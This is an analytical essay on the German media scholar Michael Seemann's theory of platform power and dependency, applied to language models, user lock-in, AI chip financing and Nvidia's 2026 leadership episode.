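# Michael Seemann on generative AI and platform power

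## Seemann's theory of platforms and dependency

Michael Seemann, who also writes as mspro, is a German cultural and media scholar. His main contribution is a theory of platform power (Plattformmacht), the power an operator gains by controlling the connections that others rely on to coordinate. He set it out in *Die Macht der Plattformen* ("The Power of Platforms", 2021), which grew out of his dissertation and deals mostly with file sharing, operating systems and social networks. He has since reworked the theory in lectures and in a German-language newsletter, *Krasse Links*, which reached No 94 in November 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, he applied the theory to AI in a 2023 study of language models and in an essay titled "AI ist ein Coup" ("AI is a coup"). In the book he explains power mainly by what an operator controls, but in the newsletter he has shifted to explaining it mainly by what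 everyone else would lose by leaving.

### Standards that somebody controls

Seemann argues that the kinds of power people usually credit to the big platforms (money, market power, data and political influence) are each largely an effect of something more basic. To isolate it, he starts by defining platforms as "expected preselections of potential connections" that make "unexpected follow-on selections of concrete connections" more likely.

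A preselection narrows the options before anyone chooses. Standards do this by fixing how people can connect, for example through a plug, a file format or the uniform layout of a Facebook profile. Algorithms do it by proposing whom or what to connect with, as when Uber shows only nearby drivers. The word "unexpected" distinguishes platforms from schools and prisons, which also arrange who meets whom, but with a foreseeable result. The word "expected" means that a published protocol becomes a platform only when people count on it.

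Seemann accepts that his definition is very wide. It covers wall sockets, A4 paper, Greenwich time, and even languages and customs. We learn almost nothing about who has power by calling something a platform, since nobody owns Greenwich time, for example. Seemann therefore needs two further ideas to explain platform power, which he treats as roughly the sum of network power and control regimes.

Network power (Netzwerkmacht) comes from the legal scholar David Singh Grewal, whose 2008 book of that name is about globalisation. The concept rests on the network effect, in which a service or standard becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Grewal argues that once a standard is widespread enough, its reach matters more than its quality to anyone deciding whether to adopt it. Each person who adopts it does so under pressure from earlier adopters and adds to the pressure on later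 ones. For example, the first users of WhatsApp could freely choose whether to use it, but a latecomer whose friends are all there loses out by refusing.

Seemann adopts Grewal's three stages of a standard. A standard is visible when many people know of it, even if only as an alternative. Seemann's example in 2021 was Twitter, which everybody had heard of but few used. A standard is unavoidable when it is so dominant that refusing it takes effort, as with WhatsApp. It is universal when people no longer notice that it is a standard, as with the wall socket. People feel a standard's pull as power only at the unavoidable stage. The same standard can also be at different stages for different groups. Instagram can seem universal to a girl in eighth grade while many adults have barely noticed it.

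Control regimes (Kontrollregimes) are the rules, written or built in, that help determine what people can do on a platform. Seemann counts six. Three apply before a connection forms: technical standards, admission of users, and search. The other three apply to existing connections: the interface, intervention in an exchange, and knowledge of the whole web of links. His example is the court case against Napster, the music-sharing service launched in 1999. Napster's lawyers relied on a 1984 ruling that had protected Sony's Betamax video recorders. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected the comparison because Sony lost control of a recorder once it had sold it, whereas Napster could find illegal songs in its index and block users. Napster was liable because of this control, which its lawyers had played down. Seemann adds that a service with strict rules but no users has no power.

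Seemann argues that an operator comes to hold both through Graphnahme, the capture of a graph, meaning a network of relations. He takes the word from the media scholar Christoph Engemann, and it echoes Landnahme, the seizure of land, which the jurist Carl Schmitt saw as the founding act of every legal order. Facebook spread campus by campus, at first with a separate site for each university. Its staff handed out flyers, courted influential students and tried to win a whole campus before moving on. The students were already friends, which Seemann considers essential because an operator can capture only relations that matter to people independently of the service. On his account, Myspace failed largely because it filled up with contacts that meant little to anybody.

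An operator that holds a graph has what Seemann calls platform sovereignty, the power to change the preselections at any time and so break users' expectations. Apple did this when it dropped the headphone jack. Hegemony, by contrast, needs no operator. The internet protocol replaced rival network protocols without anyone ordering the change, because running a second network beside it made less and less sense.

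Seemann summed this up in the title "Controllable Standards" for a talk he proposed to 39C3, the 2025 congress of Germany's Chaos Computer Club. The organisers turned it down, and he published the proposal online as *Einreichung Platformpower 39c3*. In it he dismisses three common descriptions of the digital economy, "market concentration", "techno-feudalism" and "surveillance capitalism", because he argues that they leave people "functionally blind to the mechanisms".

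The proposal is short and Seemann does not argue each case, but the book contains material for two of them. He lists market power and data power as effects, so an analysis that begins with a firm's market share or its store of data starts from the effects instead of their cause. After other manufacturers copied the interfaces of IBM's personal computer, the PC platform flourished, but IBM became one interchangeable supplier among many, and Microsoft, which made the operating system, collected the profits. Computer makers' market shares would not have shown this. As for surveillance, Seemann reads Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp mainly as the defence of a captured graph, and considers user data a lesser motive.

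Seemann's case against techno-feudalism, the idea that platform owners live off rents as landlords once did, is weaker. His own term Graphnahme is a land metaphor, and an app store that takes 30 percent of developers' revenue looks a good deal like a landlord's estate. But the feudal picture leaves out the network effect, which makes a messenger harder to leave as more people join it, unlike a tenant's field when more tenants arrive next door.

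### Paths, fallbacks and layers

The proposal ends with a demand to change how we talk about economics in general. Seemann's attempt at this is the "political economy of path opportunities". He describes his chapter in the anthology *KI und Demokratie* (2026) as his first proper text on the subject. A path opportunity (Pfadgelegenheit) is a course of action that other people, things and institutions make possible for someone. Seemann compares every path with the fallback option, the best alternative left if the present arrangement ends. He calls this option by the negotiators' abbreviation BATNA, "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

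Seemann defines dependency (Abhängigkeit, K_F_ab in his notation) as the value of the path someone is on minus the value of the fallback. He values a path with what he calls a Q-function, a machine-learning term for the return an agent can expect from an action. Its terms include the probability *p* that the path works out and the yield if it does, U_gelingt. His path model also includes the cost of starting on a path (K_F_a) and the wear of keeping it up (K_F_v).

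A thought experiment in the 2021 book, which Grewal takes from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, already contains the idea. Daisy lives in a desert town and may leave whenever she likes, but she would die in the desert. She is formally free, yet she does not stay voluntarily. In Seemann's later vocabulary, her fallback is worth almost nothing, and no one has to forbid her anything. This vocabulary is more general than the book's, so Seemann can now describe an oil exporter, a songwriter and a WhatsApp user in the same terms, whether or not a platform is involved.

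What counts as a fallback depends partly on what people believe, so Seemann divides reality into three layers: material reality (L1), what a person expects (L2), and what a person expects others to expect (L3). He holds that people have direct access only to L2, but that L1 affects it and L3 gives it structure. The three layers are part of a larger philosophy he calls "relational materialism", in which he treats expectations as material. As evidence, he points out that financial markets lend against expectations every day.

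In *Krasse Links No 93* he retells Grewal's stages in these terms. When a standard is visible, people still expect rivals beside it (L2). When it is unavoidable, everybody expects everybody else to expect this standard above all (L3), so betting on another often fails. When it is universal, its rivals have disappeared materially (L1) and nobody expects any. Hegemony covers the stages from "unavoidable" to "universal". It is a shared assumption so widely taken for granted that it deprives its rivals of support, and it need not be true. Goethe's *Faust* is hegemonic in German schools because everyone assumes that everyone ought to know it, even if far more pupils have read *Twilight*.

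The layers help explain lock-in, where leaving a service is so difficult that users stay even when they would prefer another. In 2026 a programmer named Brandon Thomas had Anthropic's AI model Claude rebuild Adobe's suite of design programs and released the result as open source. Seemann doubts that a free copy will ruin Adobe's position, because Adobe is protected by the practised hand movements of millions of employees, the need to work with colleagues, and file formats. He places this lock-in on L2 and L3 and explicitly not on L1. That is persuasive for habits and for compatibility within a team. But file formats are technical artefacts that a programmer can copy, so at least part of this barrier is material and could be overcome with the same AI tools.

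The meaning of sovereignty also changes. In the book, it meant an operator's ability to change the rules. In the vocabulary of paths, it means not having to take a path because a tolerable alternative exists. Seemann uses something like this second sense when he argues that Western states have kept control over former colonies by multiplying opportunities that exist only in dollars and euros while obstructing those countries' monetary sovereignty. An operator can be sovereign in the first sense but not the second. Apple, for example, can rewrite the rules of its App Store at will and still have no good alternative to a particular supplier.

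### What the gas price measures

*Krasse Links No 92*, from the autumn of 2026, gives the clearest example with prices. War had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, Saudi Arabia's pipeline to the Red Sea was largely out of action, and the Houthis controlled the strait of Bab al-Mandab. European buyers therefore had fewer reliable suppliers, so by Seemann's definition their dependency on the United States grew, even if nothing about American gas had changed. He adds that sellers already use this dependency to charge a premium that increases their margin. His example is liquefied gas, which was priced at about $3.10 inside the United States and $15.70 for European buyers, a gap that had widened by 83 percent in May.

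The gap comes to $12.60, four fifths of the European price. Dependency, as Seemann defines it, compares two options open to the same buyer: American gas, and whatever Europe would do without it, such as buying elsewhere, burning something else or using less. The $12.60 instead compares prices in two places. Companies have to liquefy the gas, ship it across the Atlantic and warm it up again, which means paying for plants, tankers and loans. If this cost $5, to take an illustrative figure, the remaining $7.60 would be margin. Some of that would go to traders rather than American producers, and some would come from scarcity, which raises prices even where no single seller controls the supply. Europe's alternatives limit what sellers can charge, and the price gap gives only a rough idea of how much sellers and carriers collect within that limit.

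The growth of the price gap is better evidence than its size. Liquefaction costs do not rise 83 percent in a month, so most of such a jump probably has other causes, although tanker rates can also rise sharply in wartime. If the two prices date from after the rise, the gap was about $6.90 before it. With the assumed $5 of costs, the margin would have quadrupled, from $1.90 to $7.60. That fits Seemann's account of shrinking alternatives and an ordinary shortage equally well. To tell the two apart, one would have to know whether American sellers could have held gas back or whether they competed with one another for every cargo.

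### One quantity for many things

In No 94 Seemann calls K_F_ab a deliberately "de-differentiated" term for risk, value, dependency, power and a firm's competitive moat, among other things. Combining them has some merit, because they often rise together for the same reason, which people may overlook if they treat them separately. For example, as Europe loses its other suppliers, a break with the United States would harm it more, American sellers can charge more, and their contracts become more valuable.

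But the difference between two values doesn't show how good or bad either one is. In Seemann's own account of Saudi Arabia, the blockade made the country's main export route worse, and the attacks on the pipeline made the fallback worse too. If, to use invented numbers, the main route's value fell from 100 to 40 and the fallback's from 70 to 20, the gap would shrink from 30 to 20. By the definition, Saudi Arabia would then be less dependent on its main route, even though it would plainly be in deeper trouble. The definition measures how much someone could extract by threatening to close the route, but not hardship, which "dependency" also covers in everyday speech.

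Risk raises a different problem because it involves the probability of a fall, and K_F_ab measures only the height. Seemann writes in No 94 that AI is pushing the cost of attacking computer systems towards zero and so putting the K_F_ab of every running system at stake. This changes the chance of a fall, but the height may be the same as before.

Power requires a second party. A farmer depends on rain, but that gives nobody power over the farmer. The 2021 formula handled this case well because it required control as well as reach, but the gap alone does not. Seemann partly corrects this himself in No 92, where he discusses artists and their publishers and says that each side's dependency gives the other leverage. Power therefore depends on the balance between two gaps. For example, American gas exporters who have built terminals for European customers also need a fallback in case they lose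 those customers.

Finally, value depends on who estimates it. When Nvidia dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the autumn of 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later, the company lost $1.1 trillion in market value and then regained about a trillion. The *Financial Times* asked what Huang contributes beyond an available replacement, which is the same gap Seemann describes, and found it absurd to put the figure anywhere near $1.1 trillion. Seemann takes the market's figure seriously and reads it as the price investors put on the licence others grant Huang to take enormous risks, which they would never grant a mere manager. Both readings use the same subtraction, and the definition does not settle which number is K_F_ab. Share prices could never contradict the theory if every swing counts as a measurement of K_F_ab.

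Seemann could fix much of this with his own tools. His value function separates probability, yield and costs, and the three layers let him specify whose expectation he means. He runs into trouble when he drops the inputs and argues from the single output, as when he applies K_F_ab to a Berlin politician's exclusion from her parliamentary group. Neither the path nor the fallback has a price in that case, whereas in the gas trade an analyst can at least check whether American prices follow those of Europe's other suppliers.

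## Language models, data and the dependence of users

In September 2023 the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of Germany's trade union confederation, published Seemann's literature review on how ChatGPT would affect work, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Large Language Models, ChatGPT und die Arbeitswelt der Zukunft* ("Artificial intelligence, large language models, ChatGPT and the working world of the future"). There was little research to review because ChatGPT was less than a year old. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini are all built on such models.

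The technical part is now mostly of historical interest. According to the foundation's own summary, Böckler Impuls' *Ein Job für die KI* (2023), GPT-4 was considered the most advanced model. OpenAI with its partner Microsoft, Google, Meta and China's Baidu were among the companies working on better ones. Every model still had serious gaps in its knowledge, made errors of logic and invented facts and even sources. Seemann thought the tendency to invent things was probably inherent in how the models work.

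Seemann was fairly calm about jobs. He expected AI to threaten the existence of some occupations, such as call-centre work, translation and editing gossip magazines. Builders, caretakers, nurses and doctors would adopt it like any other new software. Most of the remaining jobs, in the media, teaching, administration and consulting, would survive but change radically. He also warned that employers could use the models for surveillance, for example by measuring how carefully someone words an email.

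Seemann wrote that employers who buy AI services from outside become more dependent on the providers and could easily "end up under the wheels" too.

### A map of language

Seemann pictures a language model as a landscape of plausible paths. He explains this most fully in *Thicket of meanings* (2024), the English version of his essay "Im Dickicht der Bedeutungen". During training, the model gives every word or part of a word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, based on how words occur together across millions of texts. Directions in this space correspond to relations between words, so starting at "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to "queen".

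When a user types a request, the model follows the words one by one through this space and continues from where the request ends. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next word, given all the words before it. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities, so one very unlikely word makes the whole path unlikely. Seemann thinks human speakers face something similar: "Those who want to be understood follow the well-trodden paths."

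Seemann uses this picture to avoid the debate over whether the machine is intelligent or merely a "stochastic parrot". He argues that much of what we call intelligence is in shared language rather than in the brain or the data centre, because language contains ready-made ways of reasoning as well as words. Someone who has learned algebra or how to interpret a poem has learned a route that others laid out. A model can follow many such routes, but just as a footprint lacks most of the foot, its map lacks emotional, social and bodily dimensions.

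In *Krasse Links No 93*, Seemann finds much the same view in an *Economist* article by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, which he knows through Farrell's summary. Farrell borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, the common stock of knowledge and habits of thought. On this account, a language model turns the rambling "House of Intellect" into a set of floor plans, which show how the rooms connect but may leave out ornaments found in only one corner. An AI agent adds a harness, an ordinary computer program that carries out the model's instructions and reports the results, so the model can try another corridor when one is blocked. Seemann goes further than Barzun and treats individual intelligence as a social product too.

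### Who can own it

Seemann's argument about power starts from the premise that much intelligence lies in shared language, so a company that copies the language acquires something everybody made. He treats language as shared infrastructure and argues that models are built from everyone's writing, a few firms own the models, and people who think and work through them come to depend on those firms. In April 2023 he proposed a lecture, *Die Graphnahme der Sprache*, with the thesis that ChatGPT had captured language itself. He had used the word *Graphnahme* before, for Facebook's capture of friendships. He compared the effect of capturing language on struggles over cultural hegemony to the effect of gunpowder on war.

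It is hard to dispute that language is shared infrastructure. A word is useful because speakers can assume that others know it, and Seemann describes speaking as a series of small bets on that assumption. The claim about everyone's writing was accurate in 2023 but has become less complete, as Seemann's own account of newer training methods in *Krasse Links No 91* shows. Developers now set a model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs and passes its tests. They train the model on its successful attempts and repeat the process. The models still rely on human writing, but in programming and parts of mathematics they increasingly find solutions that nobody had written down.

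The bigger difficulty is that the word "capture" fits language poorly. Facebook's hold on a circle of friends was valuable because the same circle was less active elsewhere. But when one company copies a language, other companies can still copy it too, and several have done so. Seemann himself discusses evidence that the copies resemble one another. Jack Morris and Rishi Jha built vec2vec, a system that translates one model's internal representation of a document into another model's. Seemann takes this as proof that human semantics has general structures that the technical process alone cannot explain. The resemblance also makes any one company's representation of language less distinctive.

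The argument is stronger as a claim about what happens to language. In 2023 Seemann predicted that mainstream models would "cement" dominant ideas and push others to the margins. He returned to this in December 2025 in *Krasse Links No 75*, drawing on an *Aeon* essay by the AI researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison. English makes up 44 percent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers use for training, although only about a fifth of the world's people speak it. Hindi speakers are 7.5 percent of the world's people, but Hindi makes up only 0.2 percent of the data. Tamil, Dennison's mother tongue, has more than 86 million speakers and makes up 0.04 percent.

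Models can make such imbalances worse. In Dennison's example, 60 percent of the favourite foods in a body of text are pizza, 30 percent pasta and 10 percent biryani, but a model may answer "pizza" more than 60 times in 100. He attributes this to training for the most probable next word, but a model that had learned the proportions exactly and drew its answers from them at random would still answer "biryani" ten times in 100. The excess comes largely from companies later tuning the model towards answers that people rate highly or making it favour likely words. If the system squares each probability before drawing, 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 78, 20 and 2. Biryani then nearly disappears partly because of a setting that the operator could change, which makes that setting a control regime in Seemann's sense.

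Seemann also cites a study of what its researchers call the "Artificial Hivemind". They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, each with many possible good answers, and compared the models' responses. Individual models repeated themselves, and different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers. This is good evidence that the models' output is narrow. The researchers also raise the concern that people's own thinking may narrow as a result, but that is a separate question. The finding is evidence against any one company's power, since a user who leaves one model because its answers are conventional will get much the same answers from the next. This looks like hegemony without an operator, as with the internet protocol, and it would continue if any one of the companies closed.

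### From finding to checking

Users become dependent in a more ordinary way when an answer replaces a search. Looking something up online used to involve dead ends, chance discoveries and, quite often, the realisation that one had asked the wrong question. Seemann admits that the answer users now get is often better in some respects than what he would have found. He cites the physicist and science journalist Florian Aigner, who compares AI mathematics to planning a world trip for months and then receiving a finished photo album of oneself in Peru and Japan.

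Seemann generalises from this that people are moving from finding paths to checking them. Programmers, translators and copywriters have kept their jobs but have become editors of machine output. His definition of dependency also suggests that people who no longer search or write first drafts lose practice, so their fallback option gets worse even if the AI does not improve.

He is more optimistic about the checking. He argues in No 93 that human judgement has no fallback and therefore remains the bottleneck for all AI work. He supports this by quoting Filipe Campante, who ran an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. Some readers had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Afterwards they trusted the news less, including their own paper's, but they visited its site more and were more likely to stay subscribers. A somewhat reliable source becomes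 more valuable when reliable information becomes harder to recognise.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge released with Claude in November 2026, shows how little of a proof people may need to check themselves. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. As Seemann points out in *Krasse Links No 94*, the computer can't check whether the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. He concludes that people can judge this only once somebody understands the proof well enough, but a mathematician needs to read only the statement and its definitions, not the 17 million lines that lead up to it. This human check was necessary, but it didn't take long. Lean's community certified the proof one day after its release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November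 2026).

OpenAI published figures for its own staff's work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. People still chose the tasks, and success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. The low figure for code fits poorly with Seemann's view that models will improve fastest where a computer can check the result, since he lists programming as a prime case.

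An experiment that Seemann cites through the writer Eryk Salvaggio supports him better. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, and asked the human researchers to grade the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research. They ignored feedback and did not start over when an approach had plainly failed. For now, deciding which question to pursue and when to give up seems to be a human bottleneck, unlike checking a proof.

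Seemann also has a philosophical version of the claim, which no experiment can test. One model can check another, he says, but that gives the result no value, because only people can find something valuable. This is true by his definition, but it leaves open how many people will be needed and what they will be paid. Even if nothing can replace human judgement in general, a translator who corrects machine output competes with every other translator who can do the same. As with Seemann's artists and publishers, whoever is easier to replace gets the worse deal. Companies also sometimes skip human judgement altogether. In No 91 Seemann demands that a person check every solution before it goes into a model's training data, which he would not need to demand if companies had to do it anyway.

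### What it costs to leave

Seemann's best discussion of why users stay concerns Adobe. Brandon Thomas used Claude to make free copies of Adobe's design programs, which he published under the name ArtCraft. Even a glitchy early version came remarkably close to the originals. He went on to copy Word, PowerPoint and Excel. In theory, such copies should destroy the market for the originals. One more copy of a program costs its maker almost nothing, so nearly all of the price is margin, but the maker can charge that price only while customers have no free alternative. Seemann still expects the big suites to survive. Open-source programs have limited the power of software companies before without really displacing them, and file formats, habits and colleagues still tie users to the originals.

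By the same test, a chatbot creates little dependence. It hardly has a file format, since its input and output are text. Users mostly learn to describe what they want, a skill they can take to a competitor immediately. Colleagues can read a report without knowing which model drafted it. The interface is ordinary language, the most widespread standard there is, and no company can keep its rivals from using it. Even Thomas's programs, once written, run without Claude.

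X, formerly Twitter, has a strong hold on its users. In *Krasse Links No 92*, Seemann discusses the Apple blogger John Gruber, who stays on X because hundreds of people he wants to read post nowhere else. Users cannot take their followers with them, and those who left scattered across Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads, so no single rival could gather enough people to compete. Chatbot users have no followers to lose, and if ChatGPT's users scattered across three competitors, each user would still get a complete service.

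The strongest objection to applying Seemann's theory here is that models are replaceable. Several companies offer models of similar ability, and others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. A company whose customers could not easily leave would not normally have to pass on savings that fast.

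Seemann's own measure of dependency shows how people can grow more reliant on AI without becoming more dependent on any one company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translator's work is worth 100 with her usual model, 95 with a rival model and 40 without any AI. Her dependency on the company is the 5 she would lose by switching, while her dependency on AI is 60. The company can exploit only the 5, because she will switch if it demands more. The fourth step of Seemann's argument, from depending on models to depending on the firms that own them, therefore fails as long as the rival is available.

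Several things could widen the smaller gap. Seemann named two of them in 2023: the integration of models into word processors, email programs and search engines, and the growing reliance of businesses on outside AI services. Integration is an advantage because many people will use whatever button is already in front of them, but it mainly benefits the owner of the word processor. Microsoft could put another company's model behind the button without most users noticing, so the integration that ties users to Office may make the model's maker easier to replace. Google is in a better position because it has both the office software and the model. Seemann's point about habits and colleagues in the Adobe case also applies once a whole department has built its routines around one assistant.

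Other replies take his theory further than he does in these discussions. An assistant that remembers two years of a user's projects is harder to give up than a new one, although much of that memory consists of notes that a rival model could read if the user can export them. Agents are probably a stronger example of dependence. The harness is ordinary software, and a business can in principle put a different model into it, but performance depends on how well the two fit together. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to the company's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A business that has spent months fitting its tools to one model might see a similar drop when it switches, at least until it has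 adapted them again. This makes switching harder, though AI itself may reduce the difficulty, since these models are good at rewriting software.

App platforms would come closest to the kind of power Seemann described in 2021. If outside companies build their services inside one assistant, users go there for the services and the companies go there for the users, as happened with Windows. A rival with an equally good model would then be a worse alternative. Without such a platform, AI companies could exploit the larger gap, the 60 in the example, only if customers who wanted to leave had no other provider to switch to. That depends more on who has the data centres to run a good model for everyone than on who has such a model.

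## Chips, data centres and the money behind them

Running a good model for millions of people takes data centres full of specialised chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, mainly the hyperscalers, the few firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run data centres at the largest scale. The cloud companies buy many of their chips from Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. All of these companies spend money years before their customers' fees can cover it, so they also need investors and lenders.

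Seemann measures a company's dependence on a supplier by how much worse its next-best option is. Dependence varies a lot within the industry. Google has used AI chips of its own design since the mid-2010s, so it can resist Nvidia's prices better than a small cloud company that has built its whole business on Nvidia's chips.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In *Krasse Links No 51*, published in spring 2025, Seemann discussed a report by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that Microsoft was leasing fewer data centres and had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects. Microsoft had planned to open these sites in 2025 and 2026 and had already secured their electricity and permits, so SemiAnalysis concluded that the company was slowing down on purpose. Seemann saw signs of a bubble and called it "weird", noting that Microsoft was retreating while Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was lobbying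 for society to put nearly all its resources into AI.

He did not mention OpenAI, but its history with Microsoft suggests another explanation. Microsoft had probably let others carry part of the cost and risk of building for OpenAI. It had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would build data centres with Oracle and others. In October 2025 the two companies agreed new terms. Microsoft kept about 27 percent of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI promised to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and it also had a $300 billion contract with Oracle, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Expose* (2025). Microsoft itself kept building, and *Fortune* put its planned capital spending for 2026 at about $170 billion in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October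 2026).

These terms give each company leverage over the other. OpenAI can buy computing power elsewhere, but it still owes Microsoft the $250 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose both a huge customer and much of the value of its OpenAI shares.

In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined this partnership and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and varying degrees of influence over them. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it more expensive for a developer to change cloud providers. These contracts lock developers in without the network effects that lock users into a social network.

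### Money that comes back as sales

Economists and journalists call it circular financing when a company funds a customer that then buys the company's products. The German broadcaster DW explains that the funding can be an investment, a loan or a lease.

Suppose a chip maker buys $40 million of new shares in a young cloud company. The cloud company borrows $60 million from a bank and spends the combined $100 million on the chip maker's chips, which cost $30 million to make. The chip maker reports $100 million in sales and a gross profit of $70 million. But it has gained only $30 million in cash, because it spent $40 million on the shares and $30 million on making the chips. The other $40 million of its profit is held as shares in its own customer.

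If businesses pay enough to use the chips, the cloud company repays the bank and orders more. If the cloud company instead goes bankrupt and the bank can sell the used chips for only $35 million, the bank loses $25 million. The chip maker's shares in the cloud company are worthless, but it still has its $30 million in cash. If it had also guaranteed the loan, it would have to cover the bank's loss, leaving it with $5 million from a sale on which it had reported a profit of $70 million.

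Only the chip maker's $40 million goes round in a circle here. The bank's $60 million is new money, which it might not have lent without the chip maker's investment, because lenders rarely finance the full price of chips. Circular financing can therefore also attract outside money, and it isn't necessarily a trick. It works if enough customers eventually pay for the computing.

In the best-known case, Nvidia agreed in the autumn of 2025 that it could invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which could spend the money on more Nvidia chips. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's network of deals is propping up the AI boom* (2025), Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that borrows against its Nvidia chips and supplies OpenAI. AMD, a rival chip maker, offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to 10 percent of AMD's stock as part of a supply deal, and AMD's shares rose by 40 percent.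 Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan calls the whole arrangement a "vendor-financing circle".

Nvidia's guarantees have since become much larger than its direct investments in cloud companies like CoreWeave, which the industry calls neoclouds. By its July quarter of 2026, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, compared with just over $7 billion that it had invested or agreed to invest in these companies. Michael Parekh cites these figures, from a count by *The Information*, in *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (2026). Nvidia has promised to pay some landlords the rent if their tenants default, and to buy computing capacity. Lenders were still worried, and in October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent.

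Seemann calls Nvidia the industry's "cash pump" and its bank. David Dayen uses the same image in *The Bank of Nvidia* (2026). He argues that chip buyers in effect make deposits, and Nvidia lends against them. Unlike a bank, Nvidia can't suffer a run, because chip buyers cannot ask for their money back. But it is more exposed than a bank to a fall in demand for AI computing, because it would lose sales just as it had to start paying on its guarantees.

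### A trillion dollars for one chief executive

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, left the company on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life. Seemann writes that Nvidia fired him, but he formally resigned and the board accepted, as Joshua Hong reports in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026). Chief financial officer Colette Kress took over. On 17 November the chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it did so six days later, after President Trump had pressed for his return. Nvidia's market value then rose from about $3 trillion to about $4 trillion.

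Seemann's figure of $1.1 trillion for the earlier loss is also about right. On the day of Huang's return the shares traded at $166.60, up 32.7 percent, but shareholders from before the resignation were still down 4.1 percent, according to Rajiv Singh's *Jensen Huang is Back* (2026). The price had therefore fallen from about $174 to $125.50. For a company worth $3 trillion at the lower price, that is a loss of roughly $1.15 trillion.

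Seemann reads this swing as the price of Huang's licence to take risks, drawing on two other writers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, thinks Huang stands out for his readiness to arrange very risky credit for customers, with the mindset of a day trader. The journalist Max Read describes the dispute over Huang as a class conflict between managers and entrepreneurs. Combining the two, Seemann argues that people get their licence to act from those around them, in what he calls a permission structure (Erlaubnisstruktur), so Kress would not get Huang's licence even if she had his temperament. He adds that Huang's creditworthiness has grown, since anyone who survives such a scandal can evidently get away with a lot.

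There is some evidence that investors cared about the financing. On the day Huang resigned, *Fortune* ran Catherina Gioino's *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* (2026), which named the neoclouds as the companies with the most to lose. Legally, a guarantee binds Nvidia whoever runs it, and Nvidia had as much cash after the resignation as before. But expectations could change overnight about whether Nvidia would keep issuing such guarantees and rescue customers beyond what its contracts required. This fits Seemann's third layer, what people expect others to expect. Beatrice Nolan reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) that some investors feared Nvidia's support for the wider industry would weaken without Huang.

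But investors had other reasons to want him back. In a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026), one fund manager praised his ability to attract talented people and another called him "essentially the product manager of his company". Some investors also expected less trouble from regulators, since the government had declared that his return posed no security risk. The trillion dollars reflects all of this, as well as relief that the uncertainty was over. Seemann calls the risky lending the "obviously" decisive reason for Huang's return, but the share price alone can't show that. If Seemann is right, the neoclouds' borrowing costs should have reacted to news about Huang far more than those of customers that can pay for their own chips.

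The claim that the scandal made Huang more creditworthy has even less support. Nvidia's shares were still below their price before the resignation, and far below their October record of $239.24 (Kaitlyn Huamani and Aamer Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). The shares had lost more between that record and the resignation than after it. The first reports of the scandal may explain some of the earlier fall, but investors were also losing confidence in AI shares generally.

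### Who pays the interest

AI companies increasingly borrow the money they need, and in *Krasse Links No 92* Seemann argues that this makes credit more expensive for everyone. He quotes a Reuters report on a Goldman Sachs forecast that the hyperscalers will issue a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60 percent more than the estimate for 2026. Investors already demand about 1.15 percentage points more interest from AI-related companies than from the US government, compared with 0.78 points more from highly rated companies in general. On a $10 billion bond, the difference between the two groups of companies costs $37 million a year.

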